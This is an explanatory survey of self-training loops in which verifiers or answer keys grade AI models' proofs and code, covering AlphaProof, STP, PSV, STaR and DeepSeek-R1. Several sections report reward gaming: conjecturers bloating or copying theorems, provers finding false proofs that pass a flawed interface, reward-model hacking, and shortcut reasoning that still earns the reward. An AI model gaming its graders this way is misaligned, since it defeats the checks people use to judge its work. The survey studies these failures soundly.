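### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems. Before the 2024 problems came out, DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training and froze its settings. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The official judges had advised that solving the formal problems mattered more than translating them. The experts could not translate one combinatorics problem on the first day. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic system translated three of the five correctly, the same three that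 AlphaProof later solved.

Some problems, such as "find all functions" with some property, require finding an answer before proving it. Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each of these problems, and the right one was always among them. AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. This eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth.

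AlphaProof then proved three problems, each after two to three days of training on variants, far longer than the contestants had. One was the sixth problem, the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. A separate DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

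Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that few academic groups could afford this training and that more efficient methods are needed because the system can spend days of computation on one problem. They also note that competition problems use a fixed set of known concepts. Research mathematics adds new ones, and a system that only solves the problems it is given cannot decide which concepts are worth defining.

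### False proofs and missed ones

Lean keeps false proofs out of a training loop only if its kernel checks every proof the loop accepts. AlphaProof's environment fills open goals with a placeholder during the search, so every finished proof goes through a separate run of the standard Lean tool. This run also confirms that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

Kripner and Straka built their prover on an existing interface to Lean that, in its older version, did not send each step to Lean's kernel. The prover found 12 incorrect proofs of miniF2F problems that the interface accepted. Lean rejects the one printed in their paper. A search can produce such proofs without any intent to cheat, because it tries many tactics and keeps whatever passes. Training on these proofs would have made similar ones more likely. They changed how the interface checks each step and verified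 all of their prover's proofs separately in Lean.

The kernel can have faults too. In July 2026 a user published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. The kernel accepted the disproof because of a programming error. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a reduced version of the false proof. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that three months later Lean came with four additional kernels. One has a formal proof of its own consistency, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. The false proofs in Kripner and Straka's work bypassed the kernel, so they are not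 evidence against it.

Correct mathematics can also fail to earn a reward. AlphaProof's environment stops tactics that run too long and limits the size of numbers, so it sometimes rejects a valid step. Mathlib lacked basic notions of school geometry, such as the circle inscribed in a triangle, so DeepMind left Olympiad geometry to a different system.

### Open provers in 2026

Kripner and Straka note that DeepMind published AlphaProof's settings and pseudocode but not its data or runnable code. Their system, NanoProof, follows the same design, and they released all of it. Its network has 1 billion parameters, and its loop drew on about 97,000 automatically translated problems. The self-training took 45 hours on eight graphics processors.

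NanoProof solved 50.8% of miniF2F's test problems with 16 attempts per problem, while AlphaProof solved 96.3% with two TPU-minutes. Kripner and Straka estimate that AlphaProof used 63,000 times as much computation in total, or 17,000 times counting only its main training phase. The systems also differ in network size and in their supply of problems, so the results don't show which difference matters most.

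NanoProof also illustrates that a correct proof can be a poor example to learn from. In one typical run, a pruning routine shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. It cut one proof from 30 tactics to 3. The kernel would accept both versions, so NanoProof prunes proofs before training on them.

By late 2026 a general-purpose model could do better than AlphaProof without special training as a prover. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable-5 Lean tools and let it delegate parts of a proof to copies of itself, more than 300 in the hardest cases. The model proved 669 of 672 Putnam problems and all six from the 2026 Olympiad. The software locked each theorem's statement so that the model couldn't replace it with an easier one. A dedicated loop like AlphaProof's is therefore unnecessary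 for competition problems, but Fable-5's own training may have included similar loops.

### Lean-checked research proofs

Models were by then also producing Lean proofs of major theorems. Xena's *FLT* (2026) describes how an internal Anthropic model wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. The model followed a 1995 account of the known proof, so this was translation on an enormous scale. The same month, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid flow. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that the company put its results fully into Lean.

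On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and Lean code, with no paper. Mathematicians could therefore check that the proof was correct before they understood it.

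The risk of a mistranslated statement was small in this case because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had presented that statement well before the proof existed. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) after confirming with two separate tools that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several independent checkers accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files and ran two kernels on the proof without finding an error.

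Other Lean code needs more caution. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts around 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. A reader has to compare the formal statement with the paper before relying on a successful check.

These sources do not describe how Anthropic and OpenAI trained the models behind the research proofs. Lean checked the finished proofs, but it may or may not have graded the models' attempts during training. The proofs therefore can't show how far a loop like AlphaProof's would go with more computation, or where it would stall.

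## Models that write their own theorems and program specifications

AlphaProof was running out of formal problems by the end of its main training. A loop that writes its own problems doesn't depend on a fixed supply. A proposer invents tasks, a solver attempts them and a verifier grades the attempts. Formal verifiers suit this arrangement because the same software can check a solution to any task in its language, so a new theorem needs no answer key. But a formal verifier can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving, and most of the difficulties in these loops stem from that limitation.

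### STP and barely provable theorems

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) starts from a weakness of expert iteration on hard theorems. In one experiment, a prover made 2.5 million attempts at the about 79,000 theorems it had not yet proved, and 131 of those attempts were correct. Fine-tuning on so few proofs has almost no effect, so the loop stalls with most of its theorem pool unproved.

The Self-play Theorem Prover fills this gap with easier theorems that it writes itself. One language model both proposes the theorems, as the "conjecturer", and tries to prove them, as the "prover".

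1. The conjecturer reads a theorem that the model has already proved, the proof, and a lemma (a helper theorem) used in it. It then writes a related conjecture.
2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each selected conjecture and at each unproved theorem in an existing collection. A proof assistant checks them all.
3. The prover trains on the correct proofs of statements that it proves less than half the time.
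4. The conjecturer trains on conjectures that the prover proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts.

The fourth step rewards theorems that the prover can barely prove. False statements earn no reward because they have no proof, and easy ones earn none because the prover succeeds too often. As the prover improves, conjectures that used to qualify become too easy, so the conjecturer has to write harder ones.

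In one example, the conjecturer started from the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1. It wrote a new statement, that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for the same x and every positive whole number n. This is harder to prove, but the same technique of expanding the powers works.

The invented theorems gave the prover far more to learn from. In the experiment with 131 correct proofs, it proved at least 47% of the invented theorems but at most 0.2% of the unproved ones.

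In Lean, Dong and Ma ran STP for 48 rounds, with 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. It proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements translated from ordinary mathematical prose. The best earlier result from expert iteration was 13.2%, but it came from a different model that searched for proofs step by step, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the conjectures. In a fairer comparison, STP proved clearly more theorems than two versions of expert iteration that started from the same model and used a similar number of samples.

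Many LeanWorkbook statements cannot be proved because they were translated incorrectly or lack assumptions. When Dong and Ma inspected 20 unproved statements by hand, only 7 were provable. They estimate that a perfect prover would prove between 39% and 69% of LeanWorkbook, so STP may have proved about half of the provable statements.

LeanWorkbook was part of the training pool, so the better test is miniF2F, the set of school-competition problems on which DeepMind tested AlphaProof. With 128 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 50.4% and the final model 61.2%. A training run without miniF2F's separate validation problems reached 57.2%. Leaving the conjectures' proofs out of the final retraining lowered the score from 61.2% to 58.3%, so those proofs are useful training data as well as a way to help the prover solve more of LeanWorkbook.

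### Artificially complicated conjectures

A conjecturer rewarded for difficulty can make a theorem harder without making it deeper, for instance by joining several clauses into one long conclusion. To filter out such conjectures, STP divides the length of each conjecture's shortest proof by the length of the conjecture and discards the lowest-scoring 20% of each batch. With a 200-character proof, a 50-character statement scores 4 and a 400-character statement scores 0.5. Because the cutoff is relative, most conjectures would still pass if they all became bloated together.

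In early experiments, the conjecturer also drifted towards algebraic manipulation, even when the starting theorems included number theory. Dong and Ma partly attribute this to the many inequalities in LeanWorkbook. To reduce this drift, STP matches each unproved theorem in the collection to the most similar conjectures and gives more weight to conjectures with many matches.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), a team that includes both of STP's creators, tested longer runs in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. The system made more than 230 passes over 3,323 target theorems. For each unsolved target, the conjecturer writes a simpler, related theorem. A guide, which is a frozen, lightly fine-tuned copy of the starting model, scores the new theorem for relevance and clarity. The conjecturer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by a score for difficulty.

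When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the conjecturer collapsed into writing convoluted statements. More than 80% of its theorems ended in alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and its conclusions grew to nearly ten times the length of the targets' conclusions. The prover solved more of the conjecturer's theorems than it did with the guide, but fewer of the targets.

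Removing the guide did less damage than these figures suggest. Curves fitted to the two runs level off at 67.1% of targets with the guide and 65.5% without it, and the fitted limit can vary by about 1.1 points. Also removing the unsolved targets from the conjecturer's prompt did far more harm, and the loop then performed no better than reinforcement learning with no invented theorems. In this experiment, tying each new theorem to an unsolved target mattered more than keeping it tidy.

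Bailey and colleagues also tried a conjecturer that is never trained and so can't drift, which they compare to the fixed Gemini model that wrote AlphaProof's problem variants. The prover soon mastered the kind of theorem this conjecturer produced, and the results were worse than with the conjecturer that wrote convoluted statements.

A reward can also lead a conjecturer to copy. *CompassPlay* (2026) used the same 3,323 targets but rewarded a new theorem if training on its proof would change the prover's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the proof of the theorem that prompted it. A copy of the original theorem scores very well on this measure, and Lean accepts a correct proof of the copy like any other. By round 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near-copies, and many differed from the original only in their names.

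Multiplying the reward by a measure of how far the wording differs from the original almost eliminated the copying. The corrected system solved as many targets in 93 rounds as a system with a plain difficulty reward solved in 150. By round 150, the corrected system had solved 2,031 targets and the other had solved 2,010. Each method was run only once. The speedup may be real, but there is little evidence that the corrected system would solve many more targets in the long run.

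### Propose, Solve, Verify

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming. Because unit tests cover only some inputs, it instead uses Verus, a tool that checks programs written in Rust against a formal specification. A specification consists of preconditions, which describe the permitted inputs, and postconditions, which describe what the output must satisfy.

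For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the precondition is that the list is not empty. Two postconditions are that no element exceeds the output and that the output occurs in the list. Verus turns the program and its specification into logical conditions and passes them to an automatic solver. If Verus accepts the program, the output meets the postconditions for every input that meets the precondition. As with Lean, the guarantee covers only what the specification states. If the specification did not require the output to occur in the list, a program that always returned the largest possible integer would pass.

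The loop, called PSV, starts from existing specifications and has a solver write ten programs for each one. The share that Verus accepts determines a difficulty label:

| Label | Share of programs accepted |
|---|---|
| Easy | 80% or more |
| Medium | 20% to under 80% |
| Hard | Above 0 but under 20% |
| Impossible | 0 |

The proposer is a language model that receives twelve labelled specifications, three from each class, and writes a new one at a requested level. Its parameters never change, but it adapts because each round draws new examples from the growing pool and labels them by the current solver's results. Verus checks that each new specification is well formed before the solver sees it. Only 47.7% passed, so skipping this check would have roughly doubled the computation spent on attempts.

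The solver learns by expert iteration. Each round fine-tunes the 3-billion-parameter base model on at most one accepted program per specification.

### Why PSV ignores rejected programs

Wilf and colleagues chose expert iteration over GRPO because Verus is sound but not complete, which means it can reject correct programs. This is partly unavoidable, since no general checker for a full programming language can be both sound and complete. Verus often needs hints from the programmer, such as loop invariants (conditions that stay true on every pass through a loop), and may reject a correct program that lacks them.

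Suppose Verus accepts two of eight programs and rejects the rest, one of which is correct but lacks a needed invariant. GRPO would give that program the same advantage as the wrong ones, −0.58, and make all of its tokens less likely, including those that implement its correct algorithm. Expert iteration would leave the program out of the training data.

The argument is strongest if the goal is to write correct code. But Wilf and colleagues define the solver's task as writing code that passes Verus, and their benchmarks score it that way. By that standard, a program without a necessary invariant fails, and penalising it might teach the model to supply invariants. The researchers didn't try GRPO, so it's unclear which effect would be stronger.

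### Gains over expert iteration

The experiments compare PSV with expert iteration on the starting specifications alone, and with AlphaVerus, an earlier method that prompts a model with 50 examples. In the transfer setting, the pool starts with 274 specifications from Dafny2Verus, and the test uses other benchmarks. In the other setting, the pool starts with the test benchmark's own specifications but no human-written solutions.

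| Test benchmark | Starting specifications | AlphaVerus, pass@1 | Expert iteration, pass@1 | PSV, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Dafny2Verus | 6.5% | 11.0% | 25.3% |
| HumanEval | Dafny2Verus | 7.2% | 11.0% | 16.2% |
| MBPP | Its own | 6.5% | 3.8% | 36.8% |
| HumanEval | Its own | 7.2% | 5.6% | 19.1% |
| Dafny2Verus | Its own | 24.1% | 34.5% | 65.6% |

The first two rows are better evidence of general improvement, because the loop never trained on those benchmarks. The last three show how well a model can do on a known set of problems by inventing similar ones.

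On MBPP's own 78 specifications, expert iteration did worse than prompting, probably because the solver succeeded so rarely that each round had only a handful of programs to train on. Invented specifications supplied many more successes, as the conjectures did in STP.

### What the proposer and the verifier contribute

Wilf and colleagues removed one component at a time to measure how much each contributed. The averages below cover pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10 on all three benchmarks, with Dafny2Verus as the starting pool.

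| Version | MBPP pass@1 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Full PSV | 25.3% | 43.3% |
| No difficulty labels | 23.0% | 40.9% |
| Same prompt examples every round | 20.3% | 38.7% |
| Training on all programs, accepted or not | 11.3% | 27.9% |

Removing verification lowered scores the most by far, and left the MBPP score about the same as expert iteration without new tasks. Invented tasks therefore helped little on MBPP when the solver also trained on its failures. The experiment compares a sound filter with no filter, so it doesn't show how much worse a fallible filter, such as unit tests, would do than a sound one.

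Difficulty labels helped less, and the 2.2-point drop on MBPP without them was not statistically significant. The proposer had only loose control over difficulty. The solver's average success rate was 55% on specifications meant to be easy, 45% on medium ones and 36% on hard ones, with a wide spread in each group. Asking only for hard specifications gave an average of 41.7%, a little below the average for an even mix.

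Refreshing the examples in the prompt mattered more. When the examples stayed the same every round, 29% of the proposed specifications were unique, compared with 45% in the full system. The full system had 2.3 times as many solvable specifications to train on.

Generating more specifications per round also helped. When the loop started from MBPP's own specifications, raising the number of new ones from 1,000 to 32,000 lifted pass@1 on MBPP from 22.3% to 44.3%, or about 4.4 points per doubling, with no stall reported. In the transfer setting, going from 4,000 to 32,000 raised MBPP from 21.8% to 32.0%, but the loop stalled on HumanEval, scoring 14.4% with 4,000 and 14.3% with 32,000. Earlier work had also found little transfer from Dafny2Verus to HumanEval.

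Spreading the same number of new specifications over more rounds also helped. With 1,000 specifications in total, one round gave 21.0% on Dafny2Verus and five rounds gave 42.3%. The comparison somewhat favors more rounds, because the solver attempts the whole pool again each round and so uses more computation.

### Theorems as a graph

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) ask when such a loop could grow without limit. They treat the theorems of a formal language as points in an infinite graph. An edge may join two theorems only if every prover in the class under study succeeds on them at nearly the same rate.

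The conjecturer takes a random walk from known theorems to neighbouring ones. Chen and Li assume that it can compute a theorem's neighbours efficiently, and that a prover trained on a sample of theorems and proofs can prove nearly all theorems drawn from the same distribution. Since a prover has similar success rates on neighbouring theorems, one that can prove a theorem will find at least some proofs of the next and can train on them.

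Growth then depends on how well the graph is connected. For any finite set of theorems A, let deg(A) be the total number of neighbours its members have, counted one member at a time, and let |∂A| be the number of edges that lead out of the set. In the simplest case, the condition is that a single constant κ satisfies

κ · |∂A| ≥ deg(A)

for every finite set A. However many theorems the prover knows, a fixed share of the edges must lead to theorems outside the set.

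Suppose every theorem has d neighbours and the prover can prove a set A of n theorems. Then deg(A) is dn, so at least dn/κ edges lead out of A. Each theorem outside A can receive at most d of these edges, so at least n/κ new theorems lie one step away. If the prover learns to prove them all, the number of theorems it can prove grows by a factor of at least 1 + 1/κ each round. With κ = 4, that is at least 25% a round, or about 87-fold after 20 rounds.

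A chain of theorems, each linked only to its immediate neighbors, fails the condition. A stretch of n theorems has only two edges leading out, however large n is, so no single κ works for every n, and the prover gains at most two theorems a round.

Chen and Li's proof covers less regular graphs and allows the prover to fail on less than 1/(2κ²) of its training distribution, which is about 3% for κ = 4 and 0.5% for κ = 10. If the graph is poorly connected, the prover must therefore be more reliable, and growth is also slower.

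### Many theorems, little new knowledge

The number of provable theorems can grow exponentially even when the loop has stalled. A theorem in this model is a string of text, so a renamed copy counts as new, as does an arithmetic fact with one more term. A prover could learn millions of such variants without getting better at anything else. The renamed theorems in *CompassPlay* would raise the count in this way.

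Chen and Li therefore propose a second measure, the number of theorems within a few steps of something the prover knows. In their illustration, two provers know six theorems each. The first prover's theorems lie in one cluster and the second's are spread over two, so the second has more unfamiliar theorems within a few steps. Their improved conjecturer favors neighbors whose random walks lead to different places, because walks from near-identical theorems mostly end in the same region.

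The growth theorem's assumptions fit existing systems only loosely. STP's conjectures start from proved theorems, yet up to 53% of the conjectures got no proof in the experiment described above. The prover should almost never fail 32 times in a row on a neighbour of a theorem that it solves 30% of the time. Either STP's conjecturer takes longer steps than the growth theorem's model allows, or many of its conjectures are false, which the model rules out because every point in its graph is a theorem.

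Minimo, a 2024 system, learns to prove theorems from scratch, starting from axioms. Dong and Ma explain that it restricts the conjecturer's output so that every conjecture is valid, which is possible because it works in a simplified setting with a finite set of proof steps. Still, Chen and Li report that Minimo's conjectures grew longer and more complicated instead of deeper. Dong and Ma say it trained for only five rounds, so this drift can occur without a long run or a pretrained language model.

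The random walk also follows a fixed rule, whereas STP trains its conjecturer and has to correct the resulting drift. PSV's proposer is closer to the random walk, since its parameters stay fixed and it works from an expanding pool. PSV's results were worse when the examples in the prompt also stayed fixed, as expected if progress depends on starting each step from a newly reached point.

None of these experiments tests the prediction of exponential growth. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves that level off, but they counted solved theorems in a fixed set of 3,323, so the count couldn't keep growing exponentially. Testing the prediction would require estimating everything a prover can prove and measuring κ for real mathematics.

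A little evidence suggests that variety alone would not prevent a stall. When *CompassPlay* rewarded only a difference in wording from the original theorem, copying disappeared, but the prover solved about eight fewer targets on average than with the plain difficulty reward. Difference in wording is a much cruder measure than distance in Chen and Li's graph, and this was a single run. Still, the result agrees with Bailey and colleagues' finding that invented theorems helped only when the conjecturer had unsolved targets to work towards.

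## From STaR to DeepSeek-R1, checked against known answers

Proof assistants and tools like Verus can grade only work written in a formal language, but most problems in mathematics and science exist only in ordinary prose. Many of these problems have a known final answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice option, and a short program can compare a model's answer with it. The comparison ignores everything the model wrote before the answer, so it is much easier to apply than a proof assistant but less strict.

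### STaR

In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this comparison to teach GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to reason in writing before it answers. They had thousands of questions with answers but only a handful of worked explanations, so they used a self-training loop to produce the rest. STaR's scores are now outdated, but later methods kept the basic loop.

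1. The model reads a few worked examples, then writes an explanation and an answer for each training question.
2. A program keeps the explanations that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the right answer to the prompt as a hint and asks for an explanation again. It keeps those that now reach the right answer.
4. The original model trains on all the kept explanations, with the hints removed, and the improved model starts the next round.

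The researchers call the third step rationalization, and they added it to prevent a stall. Without hints, improvement ends when the model stops solving new questions. With the correct answer as a hint, the model can reason backwards from it. In one example from the prompt, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. The explanation that follows is that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout.

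| Test | Worked examples in the prompt only | Trained to answer directly | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 36.6% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, the loop raised GPT-J's score almost to the 73.0% achieved by a model 30 times its size that was trained to answer directly.

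GPT-J at first got fewer than 1% of two-digit addition problems right. One round with hints raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds its accuracy across all lengths was 89.5%. Without hints, it learned in stages, doing badly on sums of one length until it was good at sums one digit shorter.

The GSM8K word problems were much harder for the model. After 36 rounds without hints, it was training on solutions to only 25% of the questions. Ten more rounds with hints raised the share to 28.7%. Most of the questions therefore never contributed to training, even though every question came with an answer. This may be partly because the researchers capped training per round to save time. But the base model also has to be good enough to begin with. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get the loop started even on arithmetic.

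Researchers still use STaR as a baseline. *EpiCaR* (2026) warns that STaR's focus on accuracy often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

### ReST-EM

In 2023 Singh and colleagues trained PaLM 2 models with a loop they called ReST-EM. It samples many solutions per question, whereas STaR made one attempt before resorting to hints. ReST-EM uses no hints because hints had produced too many right answers with wrong reasoning.

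On MATH, the largest PaLM 2 model gained 6.3 points over the whole loop, but only about one of those points came from the third round. A smaller version gained 5.9. Programming gains were similar, at 5.6 and 6.4 points, but most of the improvement came in the first round. The programming score later fell, which the researchers suspect was due to overfitting. Performance also fell on HumanEval, the set of problems written to test Codex.

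Singh and colleagues also compared a model's own solutions with human ones as training data. They trained one model on a single human solution to each of about 5,000 MATH problems, and another on a single solution of its own to each. The second model did better. They suggest that a model's own solutions are easier to learn from because they are closer to what it would normally write.

ReST-EM's scores are history too. Two years later DeepSeek-R1-Zero reached 95.9% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the same benchmark.

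### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

ReST-EM ran for at most three rounds, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 reinforcement learning updates. As Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, they showed the model no worked solutions after pretraining because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it tried.

The base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. A fixed prompt required it to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, but included no advice on how to reason.

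Two rewards with equal weight graded each output. The accuracy reward checked the result, and the format reward checked that the reasoning was inside the markers. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists the reasoning tasks:

| Subject | Tasks | Accuracy check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Final number, expression or equation matches the key |
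| Programming | 17,000 competition problems and 8,000 bug fixes | Program passes the tests |
| Physics, chemistry, biology and other sciences | 22,000 | Chosen option matches the key |
| Logic | 15,000 | Option or number matches the key |

DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. Having to exclude proofs is the main drawback of using an answer key instead of a proof assistant.

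At each update, the model wrote 16 outputs for each of 32 questions, and GRPO compared the outputs for the same question with one another. This comes to about 5.3 million graded outputs over the whole run.

Guo and colleagues tracked the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are whole numbers. Accuracy on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human contestant's. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also did well on programming contests and graduate-level science questions.

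### Longer reasoning

The average response grew steadily longer, until the model was writing hundreds to thousands of tokens before answering. Neither reward is based on length. Longer responses leave room to check a result or try another method, and if they are right more often, training makes them more common. GRPO may also have helped, because PPO, the older algorithm, penalises drift from the reference model token by token. According to the supplement, this could indirectly discourage long responses.

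During training, the model began to go back over its own work. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly, which Guo and colleagues call an "aha moment". They attribute such habits to reinforcement learning, since nobody taught the model to reflect. But the base model had probably seen similar writing during pretraining. According to the supplement, the pretraining data contained a lot of worked reasoning, including web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made an existing habit more common, and researchers still dispute how much of such a gain is new ability.

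Guo and colleagues also attribute the growth in length entirely to the model's own adaptation, but a higher token limit seems to have contributed. Until step 8,200, no response could exceed 32,768 tokens. When they doubled the limit, both length and accuracy jumped. The old limit had evidently been holding the model back, perhaps because some responses were cut off before they reached an answer. The loop therefore had not exhausted its tasks after 8,200 steps.

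### Why DeepSeek avoided reward models

A learned reward model, a neural network that grades outputs, could have graded the reasoning as well as the answer. Guo and colleagues didn't use one for reasoning tasks because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the model being trained learns to produce outputs that the grader scores highly but that aren't good. Retraining the grader to catch these outputs takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. A program that compares two numbers has weaknesses too, but odd phrasing can't make it accept 12 when the correct answer is 15.

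### What R1 added

R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response, and was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, went through four more stages:

1. The base model trained on thousands of readable examples. DeepSeek made these by filtering R1-Zero's correct solutions and having people and another model rewrite them.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks followed, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
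3. DeepSeek sampled solutions from the resulting model, kept the correct ones and used about 600,000 of them for fine-tuning, along with 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation.
4. A final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning mixed reasoning tasks with general requests. Reward models graded the general requests for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

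| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese olympiad, 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

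R1's additional training stages did little for its mathematics. It scored about two points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME and nine points lower on the Chinese olympiad. After the first stage, the model was much worse than R1-Zero on both. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples. The large gains were in programming, following instructions and handling general requests.

Part of the 17-point gain on Arena-Hard in the last stage may be specific to how that benchmark judges answers, because DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on comparisons made with Arena-Hard's own judging prompt.

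### Right answers from bad reasoning

A loop that checks only final answers also trains on wrong reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly instead of giving hints, the model found more right answers, but more of them followed from wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, its written working became nonsensical and it stopped improving. Singh and colleagues sampled about as randomly and their model still improved, so the danger probably depends on how often the base model reasons correctly.

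Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, studied the problem with two puzzles in which a program can check the working as well as the answer. In one, the model has to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which means picking as many numbers as possible, in their original order, so that each is larger than the one before. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the solution is 335, 452, 606, and the answer is its length, 3.

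A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a reward for the subsequence's length alone stopped writing out its reasoning within a few updates and gave only answers. Its most common answer was right more often than before training, but it remained poor at identifying the numbers in the subsequence. Rewarding the exact subsequence instead raised the accuracy of its most common subsequence from about 8% to 42%, and its accuracy on the length from 58% to 63%.

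Alam and Rastogi conclude that the reward for length had taught the model shortcuts. They also show that features of the list, such as its longest rising run, predict the trained model's answers well but don't predict the base model's at all. This is weaker evidence of shortcuts than it seems, because some of the features are themselves rough solutions to the puzzle and would also predict the answers of a model that solved it properly. The gap between how often the model gets the length right and how often it gets the numbers right is better evidence.

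The second type of puzzle gave a different result. The model had to choose the largest possible set of activities whose times don't overlap, and the reward again checked only the number of activities. The share of puzzles on which the model's most common schedule was exactly right rose from 0.4% to 34%. Rewarding only the answer can therefore improve the working too, but two types of puzzle are too few to say which outcome is typical.

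Rewarding a correct step is not enough either. The standard solution to the scheduling puzzle starts by sorting the activities by finishing time. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only this sorting, the model learned to give the sorted list as its final answer, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. When they combined the sorting reward with rewards for the answer and the schedule, accuracy recovered, but only to about the level reached with the schedule reward alone.

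### Lucky guesses

CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. Simple rules, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, reach about 30%. A model that can work out 40% of the questions and guesses at the rest will get 52% right, and nearly a quarter of its accepted explanations will have reached the right answer by luck. Expert iteration would train on those too. Zelikman and colleagues expected the problem to be worse with yes-or-no questions. They had no way to filter out the bad explanations.

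Guessing also makes a task look more useful than it is. If a model guesses at random among four options, 16 attempts will include at least one success 99% of the time and will almost never all succeed. The group therefore has the differences in reward that GRPO learns from, but they are due to chance. About a quarter of R1-Zero's reasoning tasks were science questions with four to eight options.

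A model is less likely to guess the answer to a mathematics problem when it could be any number, but it can still guess small whole numbers. On the scheduling puzzle, where no answer exceeds 16, Alam and Rastogi found that the untrained model almost always got the right count at least once in 256 tries, but found the right schedule on only 14% of puzzles.

### Right answers marked wrong

The opposite error is to reject a correct answer, sometimes because the answer key is flawed. In one CommonsenseQA question, Billy buys coffee and waits for his wife to arrive from France, and the model must choose where he might be. The options include an airport and a train station, but the key accepts only the train station.

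More often the problem is the form of the answer. DeepSeek asked for the final answer in a specified place, such as a box, so that a program could find it. A correct answer placed elsewhere can fail the check. Training rewards the accepted form, so these failures should become rarer over a run, and some of the early improvement may come from better formatting instead of better mathematics.

Even when the program finds the answer, it has to recognise equivalent expressions. When DeepSeek filtered R1-Zero's solutions, it used algebra software to compare expressions. For some of R1's later training data, it instead gave DeepSeek-V3 the answer key and the model's answer and asked whether they agreed. A language model can accept more ways of writing the same answer, but it can also make mistakes that a fixed rule would not.

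A response that reaches its length limit before giving an answer fails, no matter how good its reasoning is. In one series of experiments at Meta, training became unstable when the limit cut off more than 10% of responses. The researchers addressed this by interrupting long reasoning with a sentence telling the model that time was up, so that it still gave an answer.

### How gains grow with training compute

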